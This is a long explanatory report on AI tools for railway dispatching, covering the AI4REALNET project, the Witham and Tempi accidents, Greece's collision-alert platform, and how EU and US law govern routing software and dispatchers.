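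The researchers then replaced each policy in turn with a simple rule. With up to 10 trains, the routing policy did as well without the departure policy as with it. In heavier traffic, the routing policy without the departure policy ended in deadlock about as often as the simplest method. The most useful advice for a dispatcher in heavy traffic may therefore be to delay a train's departure, which is also easy to understand and to refuse.

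Castagna and colleagues list the fixed track layout as a weakness of an earlier system, which learned in a detailed private simulator. This may hardly matter for a control room, because the tracks it manages seldom change. The simulator's greater realism could be worth more than the ability to handle random maps.

### Three ways to share the decisions

A policy that performs well in Flatland could advise a dispatcher or replace one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out AI4REALNET's framework for all three kinds of network. The framework allows for both roles and for an arrangement in between. The table shows how it applies to the railway.

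| | AI assists the dispatcher | Dispatcher and AI decide together | AI acts under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The software, and the dispatcher | Either | The software |
| Who decides | The dispatcher | Either, and both can act | The software, within limits the supervisor sets |
| What the person receives | Alerts, forecasts and options | The software's current actions, and proposals to accept, reject or change | Reports on how well the system is performing, and warnings of faults |
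| What the software receives | The dispatcher's decision and feedback | The dispatcher's actions, ideas and corrections | Priorities, delay thresholds and directions |
| Railway use | Recommend ways to deal with a late train | Explore and check each other's solutions | Change speeds, order, routes and platforms |

#### When the dispatcher decides

ADA-PMB already works roughly like the first arrangement, in which a person carries out every action. AI4REALNET would give the dispatcher more ways to explore the situation and provide feedback, so that the software could improve.

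#### When both can act

Joint decisions need more coordination. If the dispatcher holds a train at platform 2 while the software sends another train there to avoid a different conflict, the interlocking keeps them apart, but the second train blocks the line outside the station. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore require two-way communication between the dispatcher and the software, so that each has a record of who is doing what, when and how. A railway could also divide the work by train or by area, as signallers did when they switched off ARS in a sub-area.

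Mutual learning, which the project calls co-learning, matters most in this arrangement. The software adapts to the dispatcher's feedback, while the dispatcher learns what the software does well and where it fails. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways for software to support a person's learning, besides a well-designed interface. It can explain something, let the person explore it, ask questions that prompt reflection, or show the person patterns in their own decisions. Such patterns might show a dispatcher that they nearly always favour expresses, even when the local trains are fuller. Finding them requires a record of the dispatcher's decisions, which is as sensitive as Infrabel's log.

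Learning from the dispatcher is hard for the software because decisions don't show the reasons behind them. Suppose the software recommends on ten Friday evenings that a regional train leave on time, and the dispatcher holds the train on eight. On five of those evenings the dispatcher was waiting for passengers from a late express, and on the other three the train had a faulty door that nobody had entered in the system. From the decisions alone, the software may learn to hold the regional train on Fridays, whether or not the express is late. If the dispatcher gave a reason with each rejection, the software could distinguish the two causes, but the dispatcher would have to enter the reason during the busiest part of the shift.

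Learning by one side can also make what the other has learned out of date. A dispatcher who has learned over months that the advice is poor at one junction will keep ignoring it there after an update has fixed the problem. More dangerously, the dispatcher may keep trusting advice that an update has made worse. Software that changes every night would also be even less predictable than ARS. A railway could collect feedback continuously but update the software only on announced dates, after testing, and tell dispatchers what had changed.

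#### When the software acts

In the third arrangement, the software detects problems, decides and acts. The supervisor reviews its performance, adjusts settings such as train priorities, and judges when it needs retraining. Mussi and colleagues share Bainbridge's concerns about people who only watch automation, and add that such people become more tired. ÖBB, however, is aiming for "passive supervision".

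Their alternative is to make the person a "director" of one or more AI agents. A director might tell the agents to divert trains from a congested area to secondary routes, and the agents would work out which trains and when. Signallers working with ARS could not direct it in this way.

A director would do more than a passive supervisor, but the work would differ from a dispatcher's. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want people to be able to take over at the finest level of control if the system fails. Someone who had spent a year giving directions about whole areas would then suddenly have to place individual trains, so directors would need to do some of this detailed work regularly to stay in practice.

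Mussi and colleagues believe that rescheduling advice cannot create a dangerous situation on the railway, because the signalling works independently of the dispatcher and the AI. That is a good reason to start with rescheduling, but this argument does not cover track workers or trains running on spoken authority.

### One screen for events and advice

Dispatchers often have to piece together a situation from several systems, as they did in Sweden before STEG. AI4REALNET addresses this with a shared supervision screen, which it calls hypervision. The screen combines events from different systems and organises them by the tasks a person has to do, instead of presenting a stream of alarms. It could save dispatchers like those in Boston from sorting through routine alarms.

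Mussi and colleagues describe a prototype with four panels. Their illustration comes from a power grid, but each panel has a natural railway equivalent.

| Panel | In the power-grid example | A railway equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Map of the grid | Map of tracks and trains |
| Alerts | A line loaded to 112 percent | Two trains due on the same single track |
| Timeline | Past and coming events | When each conflict will happen |
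| Recommendations | Switch connections or reduce a generator's output | Hold a train or change its platform |

Putting alerts and recommendations side by side would remove the search that slowed ADA-PMB's users. It would also give the software more influence over what the dispatcher looks at. If the software ranked a minor delay above a stopped train, a dispatcher who followed the list would deal with the stopped train too late. News that arrives only by radio or telephone would be missing from the list unless someone typed it in.

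Mussi and colleagues also suggest estimating a person's stress and mental performance from physiological data and adapting the screen accordingly. This could spare an overloaded dispatcher some minor alerts, but the measurements would have to be more reliable than the heart-rate readings in the Swedish order-management trial. If the software hid alerts without telling the dispatcher, a dispatcher who saw no alert would also not know whether all was well or an alert had been hidden because they were rated too tired.

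### Evidence for and against the dispatcher's own plan

When an assistant recommends one solution, the dispatcher is left to accept or reject it. Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025), in *The supportive AI framework*, argue that this often overstrains people, and propose software that supports a person's own thinking. One example is evaluative decision support, which presents evidence for and against several options, including ones the person has thought of, without recommending one.

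Suppose an express is catching up with a regional train and the dispatcher is thinking of holding the regional train at station X. An evaluative tool could respond like this:

| Dispatcher's option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the regional train at X | The express arrives five minutes earlier | The regional train blocks a platform that a freight train needs at 10:31 |
| Hold it at Y, one station later | The platform at Y is free | The express follows the regional train for another six minutes |

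The dispatcher might choose Y, or might choose X because they know the freight train will be late. An ADA-PMB card for X would let the dispatcher accept or reject it, but would not show the freight train or the alternative.

The best argument for this approach is that dispatchers begin with what they know. A dispatcher who has heard by telephone that a track is closed will not propose a plan that uses it, even if the closure is missing from the data. Dispatchers also keep practising the skill they will need if the software fails. Because the tool has to present the arguments against each option, they are less likely to accept a plan just because the computer suggested it.

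People can still read only the evidence that suits them, as they could with the Italian prototype. Dispatchers, particularly new ones, may also fail to think of the best option. To help, the software could add its own option after the dispatcher has entered one, so that its suggestion doesn't shape the dispatcher's first idea.

The greater drawback is the time required. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues use a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. On a railway, if a train reaches a junction at 10:20 and the signaller needs three minutes to arrange a new route, the dispatcher has to decide by 10:17.

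Suppose six conflicts must all be settled within six minutes. Judging a recommendation takes 30 seconds, while thinking of an option and weighing the evidence takes 90. The dispatcher could judge all six recommendations in three minutes, but could evaluate only four conflicts fully in six. If *x* is the number the dispatcher evaluates fully, the rest get a quick judgement, and

90*x* + 30(6 − *x*) ≤ 360, so *x* ≤ 3.

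The dispatcher can therefore evaluate three conflicts properly and rely on recommendations for the others. This seems a sensible compromise, provided those three are where a mistake would have the worst consequences. But the dispatcher may need the software's help to identify them, which brings back some of the dependence that evaluation was meant to avoid.

Power-grid operators have more time than railway dispatchers. GridOptions, a tool in use in a grid control room, looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Even so, Leyli-abadi and colleagues list as a future improvement that operators could enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. Experience with GridOptions is therefore encouraging for comparing the software's options, but it does not yet cover comparing them with a dispatcher's own plan, which would help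 most when the dispatcher has information the software lacks.

### No published trial with dispatchers

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns and includes workload, trust and user experience. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to September 2025, counts 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios but gives no results from dispatchers and no number of participants.

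CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists the project's publications, which include a user evaluation of a power-grid tool but none of a railway tool. As of mid-2026, no published AI4REALNET trial with railway dispatchers could be found. Another paper, *Cooperation between a human traffic manager and an AI assistant*, reports user tests of a railway assistant, but describes the results as preliminary and the experiments as limited in scale.

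| Part of the project | Demonstrated | Proposed or still untested with dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Castagna's two policies, with up to 80 simulated trains | Mixed speeds, and advice to a working dispatcher |
| Shared supervision screen | A working tool, which the project demonstrated for railways | Whether it lowers workload or improves decisions |
| Evaluative support | GridOptions, in a power-grid control room | Evidence on a dispatcher's own plan during a disruption |
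| Mutual learning | Algorithms that learn from people's choices | Whether dispatcher and software both improve |
| The director's role | A definition, and software agents that negotiate under supervision | Whether directors stay alert and keep their skills |

The lack of trials matters most for the claims about people. Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence exists on how greater transparency affects response time, workload and situation awareness. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, by Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler (2025), offers criteria for judging whether a person's role in working with an AI is motivating. A dispatcher's job could meet all of these criteria and the dispatcher could still make worse decisions, so a trial would have to measure both motivation and decision quality.

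Flatland would be a poor setting for that trial. On a random grid with invented cities, experienced dispatchers could not use what they know about their own platforms, junctions and drivers, so the software would look better than it should. A fairer test would simulate the dispatchers' own area and include some facts that reach them only by telephone. Each dispatcher could handle similar disruptions both with a single recommendation and with evaluative support, in varying order. The researchers would make some of the software's forecasts wrong on purpose, then count how many of those the dispatchers caught and how many conflicts they had no time to settle.

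## Witham and Tempi: two accidents and the limits of route-setting technology

The fatal accidents at Witham in England in 2013 and near Tempi in Greece in 2023 did not involve modern AI, but they matter for routing tools because Mussi and colleagues rely on the signalling to keep bad rescheduling advice from becoming dangerous. At Witham, the interlocking kept the trains apart, but a programming rule in the automatic route setting (ARS) system made people wait longer at a level crossing, which may have influenced a cyclist who rode past a red light. The accident can show how a routing rule affects people outside the trains. Near Tempi, a station master did not use an automatic method of setting a route, and two trains collided head-on, which can show what may happen when nothing catches a routing mistake. Neither accident shows how dispatchers respond to recommendations.

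### A red light that lasted 45 seconds

On the evening of 24 January 2013, a train from London to Norwich killed a cyclist at Motts Lane, a crossing for walkers, cyclists and horse riders about 700 metres beyond Witham station. He was on his way to a night shift and had used the crossing regularly for about six years. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates British rail accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the events in *Fatal accident at Motts Lane level crossing, Witham, Essex* (2014).

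People opened the gates at Motts Lane themselves and relied on small red and green lights and an alarm. The lights had to turn red at least 40 seconds before the fastest train could arrive. They worked properly that evening, turning red about 45 seconds before the train reached the crossing. The train had passed through Witham without stopping, at almost 100 mph (160 km/h).

ARS and the signallers had not lengthened the wait for this train, although they had done so for trains that stopped at Witham. The cyclist had used the crossing for years under those conditions.

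### How other waits grew to several minutes

A train that stops at Witham takes much longer to reach the crossing than one that runs through, so the designers provided two settings. With the "non-stopping" setting, the crossing lights turned red when a train was 1,917 metres away, a distance it covers in about 42 seconds at full speed. With the "stopping" setting, the signal at the end of the platform stayed red while the train drew in. The crossing lights turned red 75 seconds later, and the platform signal cleared ten seconds after that. A train that left as soon as the signal cleared would reach the crossing about 44 seconds after the crossing lights turned red.

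| Train | Setting | Who set the route | Red light before the train arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs through Witham | Non-stopping | Either | About 40 seconds |
| Stops at Witham | Stopping | Signaller, before the train reached the platform | About 44 seconds |
| Stops at Witham | Stopping | ARS | At least 90 seconds |
| Stops at Witham | Non-stopping | Either | At least 3 minutes 30 seconds |

Some signallers used the non-stopping setting for every train from London. Signals around Witham are closer together than usual, so a red signal at the end of the platform slowed trains before they reached the station, and late drivers sometimes asked for a clear run. Signallers also disliked sending a train towards a red signal when they saw no reason to, because the driver might pass the signal.

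These reasons were sensible to anyone who did not know about the effect on the crossing. RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained or briefed signallers on the stopping setting between 1996 and the accident, or that local managers knew about its safety implications. The crossing had no public telephone, and nobody had ever contacted the control centre to ask why the light stayed red for so long.

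Selecting the right setting solved only part of the problem. ARS waited until a stopping train was at the platform before it set the route ahead. Its designer apparently meant this to keep the crossing open longer, without realising that the interlocking already had a 75-second delay for that purpose. The interlocking applied that delay only if the route was already set when the train arrived. When ARS set the route afterwards, the crossing lights turned red at once, while passengers were still getting on and off.

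Based on the shortest waits in the table, the wrong setting added two minutes and the ARS rule another 46 seconds. The day after the accident, Network Rail told signallers to use the correct setting for each train, which cut the wait for a stopping train to between 1.5 and 3.5 minutes. To remove the rest of the added wait, ARS would have had to set the route slightly earlier, when the train was on the last section of track before the platform.

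Each delay made sense by itself. Testing ARS alone would have shown it postponing the route as intended, and testing the interlocking alone could have shown the 75-second delay working correctly. The fault could be seen only by timing the lights while both were running, and RAIB found no evidence that any of the Network Rail staff who visited the crossing had timed them. A letter from the rail regulator lists the recommendation that Network Rail review how it designs ARS near level crossings as "Implemented" (Stewart, 2017, *RAIB Report*).

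### What people learned from the red light

Before the accident, the crossing was probably closed for about 50 minutes of each two-hour peak period. If two stopping trains followed each other, the wait could reach about eight minutes. People at the gate could often see a train standing in the station and no other train nearby. A red light could therefore mean a train was waiting at a platform, or that one would arrive in under a minute at 100 mph. ARS reminders were similarly ambiguous, but signallers at least knew both meanings.

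In daylight, people could look along the straight track to see which it was. After dark, RAIB's observers had trouble picking out a train's headlight among the station lights, and they could not clearly tell that a train was approaching until it was less than five seconds away.

RAIB also watched the crossing for two hours one evening in September 2013, when signallers were using the correct settings. Of the 56 people who used it, seven crossed on red, all during the longest wait, which lasted 4 minutes 39 seconds while two trains passed. Four crossed after 70 seconds and three just after the first train had gone. This fits the idea that long waits encourage people to cross, but people may also have copied each other, so the seven decisions may not have been independent.

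A European study of road crossings, cited by RAIB, gives some further support. It found that 38 percent of pedestrians crossed on red when the wait was 40 to 60 seconds, compared with 18 percent when it was under 30 seconds. By that measure, even the intended wait at Motts Lane was long. Someone with a bicycle needed about 11.5 seconds to cross. The 40-second minimum allowed for horse riders, but RAIB found no evidence that anyone had ever taken a horse across.

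### What RAIB counted as a cause

RAIB calls a factor causal if the accident would not have happened without it. It was much more certain about some factors than others.

| RAIB's category | Finding |
|---|---|
| Immediate cause | The cyclist moved onto the crossing in front of the train |
| Causal factors | He disregarded the red light and the alarm, and Network Rail had not replaced the crossing with a bridge |
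| Possible causal factor | He did not see the train, misjudged its speed and position, or thought it was standing still |
| Possible reason for disregarding the light | He was used to long waits |
| Contributors to the long waits | The 40-second minimum, the signallers' use of the non-stopping setting, and the ARS rule |

ARS appears only in the last row, as one of three contributors to a factor that may have influenced the cyclist. A bridge would have prevented the accident however long the lights stayed red. Network Rail's risk assessment had recommended one in 2003. In August 2012 a planning inspector refused permission to close the crossing, mainly because the application contained no formal commitment to build the bridge.

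It would therefore be wrong to say that ARS killed the cyclist, but the Witham accident weakens the argument that signalling makes routing decisions harmless. The interlocking could not make people obey the lights, and it did not limit how long they had to wait.

An optimiser that scores plans only by train delay would have the same gap. It would give the same score to two plans with equal delay, even if one ran two trains so close together that the crossing stayed closed for five minutes, while the other closed it twice for 90 seconds. A railway could have the software calculate the closure time at each crossing and show the dispatcher any plan that exceeds a limit. The calculation would have to include the signalling's own delays, which the designer of the ARS rule had overlooked.

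An interlocking can also permit an unsafe signal if its data are wrong. Bickell's *Automation in railway control* describes a 2008 case at Milton Keynes in which a driver saw a signal turn green briefly although a train was in the section ahead. Some data were missing from the interlocking, and the designer, the design checker and the tester had all failed to notice. Such errors are a reason to test the complete system whenever a railway connects new routing software to an interlocking.

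### The forgotten turnout near Tempi

On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided near Tempi, on the main line from Athens to Thessaloniki, killing 57 people. The trains had been travelling towards each other on the same track, according to *Learning from the Tempi accident* (Accou, 2025), a European Union Agency for Railways presentation.

The passenger train, IC-62, had left Larissa station. According to Railway Gazette's summary of the report by EODASAAM, the Greek body that investigates rail and air accidents, the station master could have set the train's route automatically, which would have put every turnout (a set of points) in the correct position. Instead, he ordered manual operation and forgot to set one turnout correctly.

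With the automated method, a station master chooses where the train should go and the equipment works out the position of each turnout. When he sets the turnouts manually, he has to remember every one. The automated method is much simpler than ARS or ADA-PMB because it only carries out a plan and does not decide which train goes first. Experts in the British research rated carrying out a plan as the easiest step. But leaving out part of an easy step can still have the worst consequences, so difficulty is a poor guide to whether a task is worth automating.

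EODASAAM calls the forgotten turnout the immediate cause. As at Witham, the immediate cause only partly explains the accident. Railway Gazette reports that the investigation exposed serious systemic failures in the Greek railway sector and led to 17 recommendations. Even a well-trained station master on a quiet night will occasionally forget something, and a heavy workload or poor training makes this more likely. A railway therefore also needs some way to detect a wrong route or stop the trains, but near Tempi neither people nor equipment stopped them in time.

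Software might have helped by comparing the position of each turnout with the track IC-62 was due to take, and alerting the station master to the difference before departure. A false alarm would have done little harm, because the train was still standing in the station. A better optimiser would not have helped if the station master could still set the route by hand.

More than three years later, in September 2026, the politician Konstantinos Kyranakis announced that signalling and remote control were in full operation between Athens and Thessaloniki. Skai.gr's *Κυρανάκης* (2026) reports his claim that trains cannot collide again as long as the current systems stay in operation. But equipment fails, and engineers switch it off for repairs. Staff can also bypass equipment that works, as the dispatcher did near Piteå.

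### Greece's collision alerts

Greece has also introduced a platform that tracks trains by satellite and warns of possible collisions. Kyranakis, by then a former deputy transport minister, presented it in Piraeus on 10 November 2026. It had been open to the public since February.

The platform has to know which track a train is on. Ordinary GPS can be wrong by about 15 metres, so two trains passing safely on neighbouring tracks could appear about to collide, and two on the same track could appear safe. Newpost.gr's *Σιδηρόδρομος* (2026) reports that corrections from the Greek land registry's positioning system reduce the error to as little as 5 centimetres. The developers also mapped about 1,650 km of line.

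*Τι αλλάζει στην ασφάλεια και στον έλεγχο των τρένων με το railway.gov.gr* (Κομνηνού, 2026) describes a scenario that Kyranakis presented, in which two trains are on course for a collision and an alert automatically appears at the platform's operations centre. The operator coordinates contact with the drivers, who confirm the order to stop. The platform records the alert, the communication, the reaction time and the person responsible for each action. Κομνηνού also reports that 134 locomotives have the equipment and send their positions by satellite, because much of the route through the mountains has no mobile coverage.

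A collision alert warns a person of danger and leaves the response to them, whereas ÖBB's countdown leads to automatic action. If the Greek operator ignores the alert, both trains keep moving unless a driver or another protection system stops them. Newpost.gr describes the platform as an additional safeguard that does not replace signalling or remote control.

AI has at most a small part in this. Madata.GR's *Νέα εποχή στην ασφάλεια των σιδηροδρόμων με το railway.gov.gr* (2026) describes AI as a tool for checking conversations, while Newpost.gr mentions it only in general terms. A program can use two trains' positions, tracks, directions and speeds to calculate whether they are on a collision course, without machine learning. Checking conversations could also be useful, since Chase and colleagues found that people on the radio missed nearly all communication errors. But it could prevent an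 accident only if it caught the error during the call. Reviewing recordings afterwards would mainly help with training.

#### How early the alert has to come

An alert is useful only if the trains are still far enough apart for both to stop. Let *v* be a train's speed, *t* the time from the alert until its driver brakes, and *a* its rate of braking. The distance needed between the trains is

*v*₁*t*₁ + *v*₁² / (2*a*₁) + *v*₂*t*₂ + *v*₂² / (2*a*₂)

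In an invented example, a passenger train travels at 144 km/h (40 metres per second) towards a freight train approaching at 72 km/h (20 metres per second). The passenger train brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared and needs 1,000 metres to stop. The freight train brakes at 0.4 metres per second squared and needs 500 metres.

| What the operator does | Passenger train brakes after | Freight train brakes after | Distance needed |
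|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches both drivers in one call | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 5.1 km |
| Calls the passenger train first | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 6.3 km |
| Calls the freight train first | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 7.5 km |
| Checks the alert for a minute, then reaches both | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 8.7 km |

Equipment that braked both trains immediately would need only 1.5 km. If an operator has to call the drivers separately, calling the faster train first saves 1.2 km in this example. The alert could therefore show which driver to call first, or include one button that orders both to stop. An operator under pressure should not have to look up train numbers, as dispatchers did in the ADA-PMB pilots.

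#### False alarms and missed alarms

Alerts early enough to be useful are also more likely to be false. On single track, two trains often head towards each other before one turns into a passing loop. Software that used only their positions and directions would raise an alarm at every such meeting. To avoid this, it would need data on where the trains were due to meet and whether the route into the loop was set. It could also wait until the trains were closer, but that would leave too little time to stop them.

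If the operator gets one false alarm a day and a real one every three years, the real alarm would follow more than a thousand false ones. An operator who stopped the trains every time would cause a needless delay each day and might come under pressure to check first. In the example above, a minute spent checking adds 3.6 km to the distance needed. Knowing that the platform records who was responsible might make the operator even more reluctant to stop trains without checking.

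Faulty equipment, a lost satellite link or a map error could cause a missed alarm. The software needs the positions of both trains to calculate a collision course. If tracking works on 95 percent of trains at any moment and failures are independent, it works on both trains only about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The operator's screen should show which trains the system is not tracking, so that nobody takes the absence of an alert as proof that the line is safe.

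Missed alarms would do the most harm if staff came to rely on the platform and checked routes less carefully. The railway could test for this, and for slow responses, with unannounced simulator drills that include both false alerts and trains missing from the screen. It could compare the results with the reaction times the platform already records, which run until both drivers brake.

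## European and American law: duties for the tool and for the dispatcher

The ARS rule at Witham was ordinary software following its designer's instructions, so the European Union's AI Act would probably not have covered it even if the Act had existed in 2013. European rail safety law applies to changes on the railway whether or not they involve AI. In the United States, a certification rule applies to dispatchers themselves.

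Two invented products can show how these laws differ. The first, Adviser, recommends that an express overtake a regional train, and nothing happens until the dispatcher accepts. The second, Router, itself decides on the overtaking and sends the route request to the interlocking. A tool with a countdown, like ÖBB's, works like Router when the dispatcher doesn't answer in time.

Both products probably count as AI under the Act, which covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions, even if it does not learn from data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It lists codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, including one for systems based on search and optimisation.

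### Rail is not on the critical-infrastructure list

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a product that other EU safety laws regulate.

Annex III's entry for critical infrastructure leaves out railways. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, it covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Parliament proposed adding rail and air traffic in 2023, but the final text did not include them, and the Omnibus left the entry unchanged. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive does treat railways as critical, so the two laws are easy to confuse. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, draws them as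 overlapping circles.

The road-traffic examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest how it might treat Router and Adviser if legislators added rail. Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything is not. Router resembles the software that adjusts the lights, although an interlocking would also check its commands, and Adviser resembles the analysis software. The Commission also counts a translation tool as high-risk if a public-transport control centre needs it to talk to drivers. It gives no rail example, but mistranslating an authority to enter a section of track could be dangerous.

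Annex III's entry on employment may matter more to a railway control room. It covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A workload forecaster like Infrabel's uses each controller's experience and training, and may lead a supervisor to move work between people, so the entry might cover it. The Act's human-oversight duties would then apply directly to software that monitors dispatchers but not to software that routes trains.

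### How the AI Act leaves rail to later rules

An AI system is also high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess that product. The relevant product laws are listed in two sections of *Annex I*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Section B includes the rail interoperability directive, 2016/797, along with laws on motor vehicles.

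For high-risk systems under Section B laws, Article 2(2) removes almost all of the Act's direct duties. Three parts still apply:

- Article 6(1), which decides whether the system is high-risk.
- Article 60a, which the Omnibus added. It lets a member state allow tests in real-world conditions, under a plan that the supplier agrees with the authorities.
- Articles 102 to 112, which include amendments to other EU laws.

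Some rules on supervised testing environments, called regulatory sandboxes, will also apply once rail law has incorporated the Act's requirements.

Article 14, on human oversight, therefore does not apply directly to a railway routing tool and can affect one only through later rail rules. The European Commission's *Article 106* shows the amendment to the rail directive. Under that amendment, when the Commission adopts certain further rules about AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account".

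This wording leaves the Commission a lot of freedom and sets no deadline. The European Union was stricter about machinery than about rail. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B, and the Commission must write the corresponding requirements into machinery law so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to rail law, since railways already have specialised safety authorities and two separate approvals for the same signalling product could conflict. Under Recital 49, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 106 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2016/797*, the Commission should not interfere with each sector's existing authorities and procedures. Ireland's rail regulator is already preparing for possible new responsibilities over AI in rail, according to CRR's *Artificial Intelligence*. But until the Commission adopts the rail rules, a dispatcher with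 a confusing routing tool cannot rely on Article 14 to demand a better one.

### When a routing tool is a safety component

Article 106 covers only safety components, so it still matters whether a tool is classified as one. Under the amended definition, a safety component is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or endangers them if it fails. Optimisation is not a safety purpose, but an optimiser can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

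The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates this with household heating. Software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating is not, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill.

Adviser is like the heating schedule as long as its bad recommendations only cause delay. Router is harder to classify. If it requests conflicting routes, the interlocking rejects them, which is a good argument that Router's failure isn't dangerous. But a version of Router might also remove the block on a closed track when it calculates that the work should be finished. If the work overran, Router could send a train towards the crew, and the interlocking might have no way to detect them. That version would be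 a safety component. Adviser might become one too if it recommended when to remove the block.

The need for an outside assessment is a separate condition. The rail directive treats traffic management as a functional subsystem, meaning procedures and related equipment. It requires outside verification mainly for structural subsystems, such as trackside signalling. A planning tool that a railway buys separately may therefore not be high-risk, but Router might be if a supplier sold it as part of the signalling.

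Article 4 of the AI Act already requires suppliers and users of AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, though they need not guarantee a particular level. It applies to Adviser if Adviser is not high-risk. If Router is high-risk under the rail directive, Article 2(2), read literally, exempts it from Article 4 and most of the rest of the Act. Oddly, the railway would then have a duty under the Act to train dispatchers who receive advice, but not dispatchers whose software sets the routes.

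### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 doesn't yet apply, even to the systems it covers directly. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under product law. It still matters to railways because the Commission must consider it when writing later rail rules.

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures should suit the risk, the context and how much the system does by itself. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do. The last two columns apply each point to the invented products.

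| Ability | With Adviser | With Router |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect faults | Know which facts it lacks, such as crew duties | See planned routes early enough to spot a bad one |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Notice when accepting has become a habit | Notice when letting it run has become a habit |
| Interpret the output correctly | See how the overtaking affects each train | See why a train is waiting |
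| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Reject the recommendation | Block the move before Router sets the route |
| Interrupt the system safely | Close it and dispatch without advice | Stop new routes while the interlocking protects existing ones |

Router is much harder to override than Adviser, because a dispatcher who disagrees has to act in time. Once a train is close to a signal, cancelling its route may mean stopping it abruptly and waiting for the interlocking to release the track. A stop button can halt the trains safely, but the dispatcher still has to take over their routes.

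#### Automation bias as a legal term

Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Article 14 mentions it particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations. That description fits Adviser better than Router, although Router's mistakes take effect without anybody accepting them.

The AI Act requires suppliers to enable people to stay aware of automation bias, but not to prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, Adviser's supplier could put a warning on every recommendation. If the railway then gave one dispatcher so large an area that there were only ten seconds to judge each recommendation, the dispatcher would probably accept most of them anyway. The railway would have caused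 much of the over-reliance, even though the duty to design for awareness fell on the supplier. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on the bias.

Regulators would also have trouble checking compliance. The 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective or when a person recognises automation bias. A questionnaire could show that dispatchers know what the term means, but not whether they act on that knowledge.

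### What European rail safety law already requires

Rail safety law and the duty not to discriminate between train companies already apply to both products. Under the Railway Safety Directive, 2016/798, a company that manages a network must have a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk. Regulation 2018/762 requires the company, as part of that system, to assess risks from human and organisational factors, including workload, job design and fatigue. The company must also use recognised human-factors methods and take account of people's abilities and limits in the design and use of equipment.

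These duties fall on the railway, which controls staffing, procedures and the choice of tool. A railway that introduced Adviser without examining its effect on workload would struggle to show that it had complied. However, the regulation sets neither a maximum workload nor the number of bad recommendations a dispatcher should catch.

Regulation 402/2013 adds a procedure for technical, operational and organisational changes. The railway first decides whether a change affects safety. If it does, the railway uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant.

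| Criterion | How it might apply |
|---|---|
| Worst credible result of a failure, given other safeguards | Usually delay with Adviser, but possibly danger to a track crew if Router can remove blocks |
| Novelty | Either product may be new to the railway |
| Complexity | Router has to work with the interlocking as well as the timetable |
| Difficulty of monitoring the change and stepping in | Dispatchers must act on each recommendation from Adviser, but could miss a route set by Router |
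| Difficulty of going back | Much greater once the railway has reduced its staff |
| Other recent changes | Several small updates could gradually turn Adviser into Router |

The last criterion is especially useful for software. A supplier might first add a button that accepts all routine recommendations, then a countdown, then automatic acceptance at night. Each update could look minor, but the railway has to consider it together with earlier safety-related changes that it did not judge significant.

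For a significant change, the railway must define the system, including the people in it and its connections to other systems, and identify the hazards. It must then show that the risks are acceptable by following established codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body assesses the work. If the change isn't significant, the railway records why and controls the risk through its ordinary safety management.

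Router would probably count as significant on most railways, while Adviser might or might not. The railway makes that judgement itself, so it has an incentive to describe a tool as merely advisory and avoid the independent assessment. The procedure also depends on somebody recognising the hazard.

### The American rule on dispatchers

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024) created Part 245 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its purpose, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 245.1*, is to ensure that only people who meet minimum federal safety standards work as dispatchers. Each railroad must have a written certification program. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 245.101*, the railroad must review a candidate's safety record as a motorist and at other railroads, and check for substance abuse. It must also train dispatchers, verify their knowledge and skills,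 and have a process for revoking certificates.

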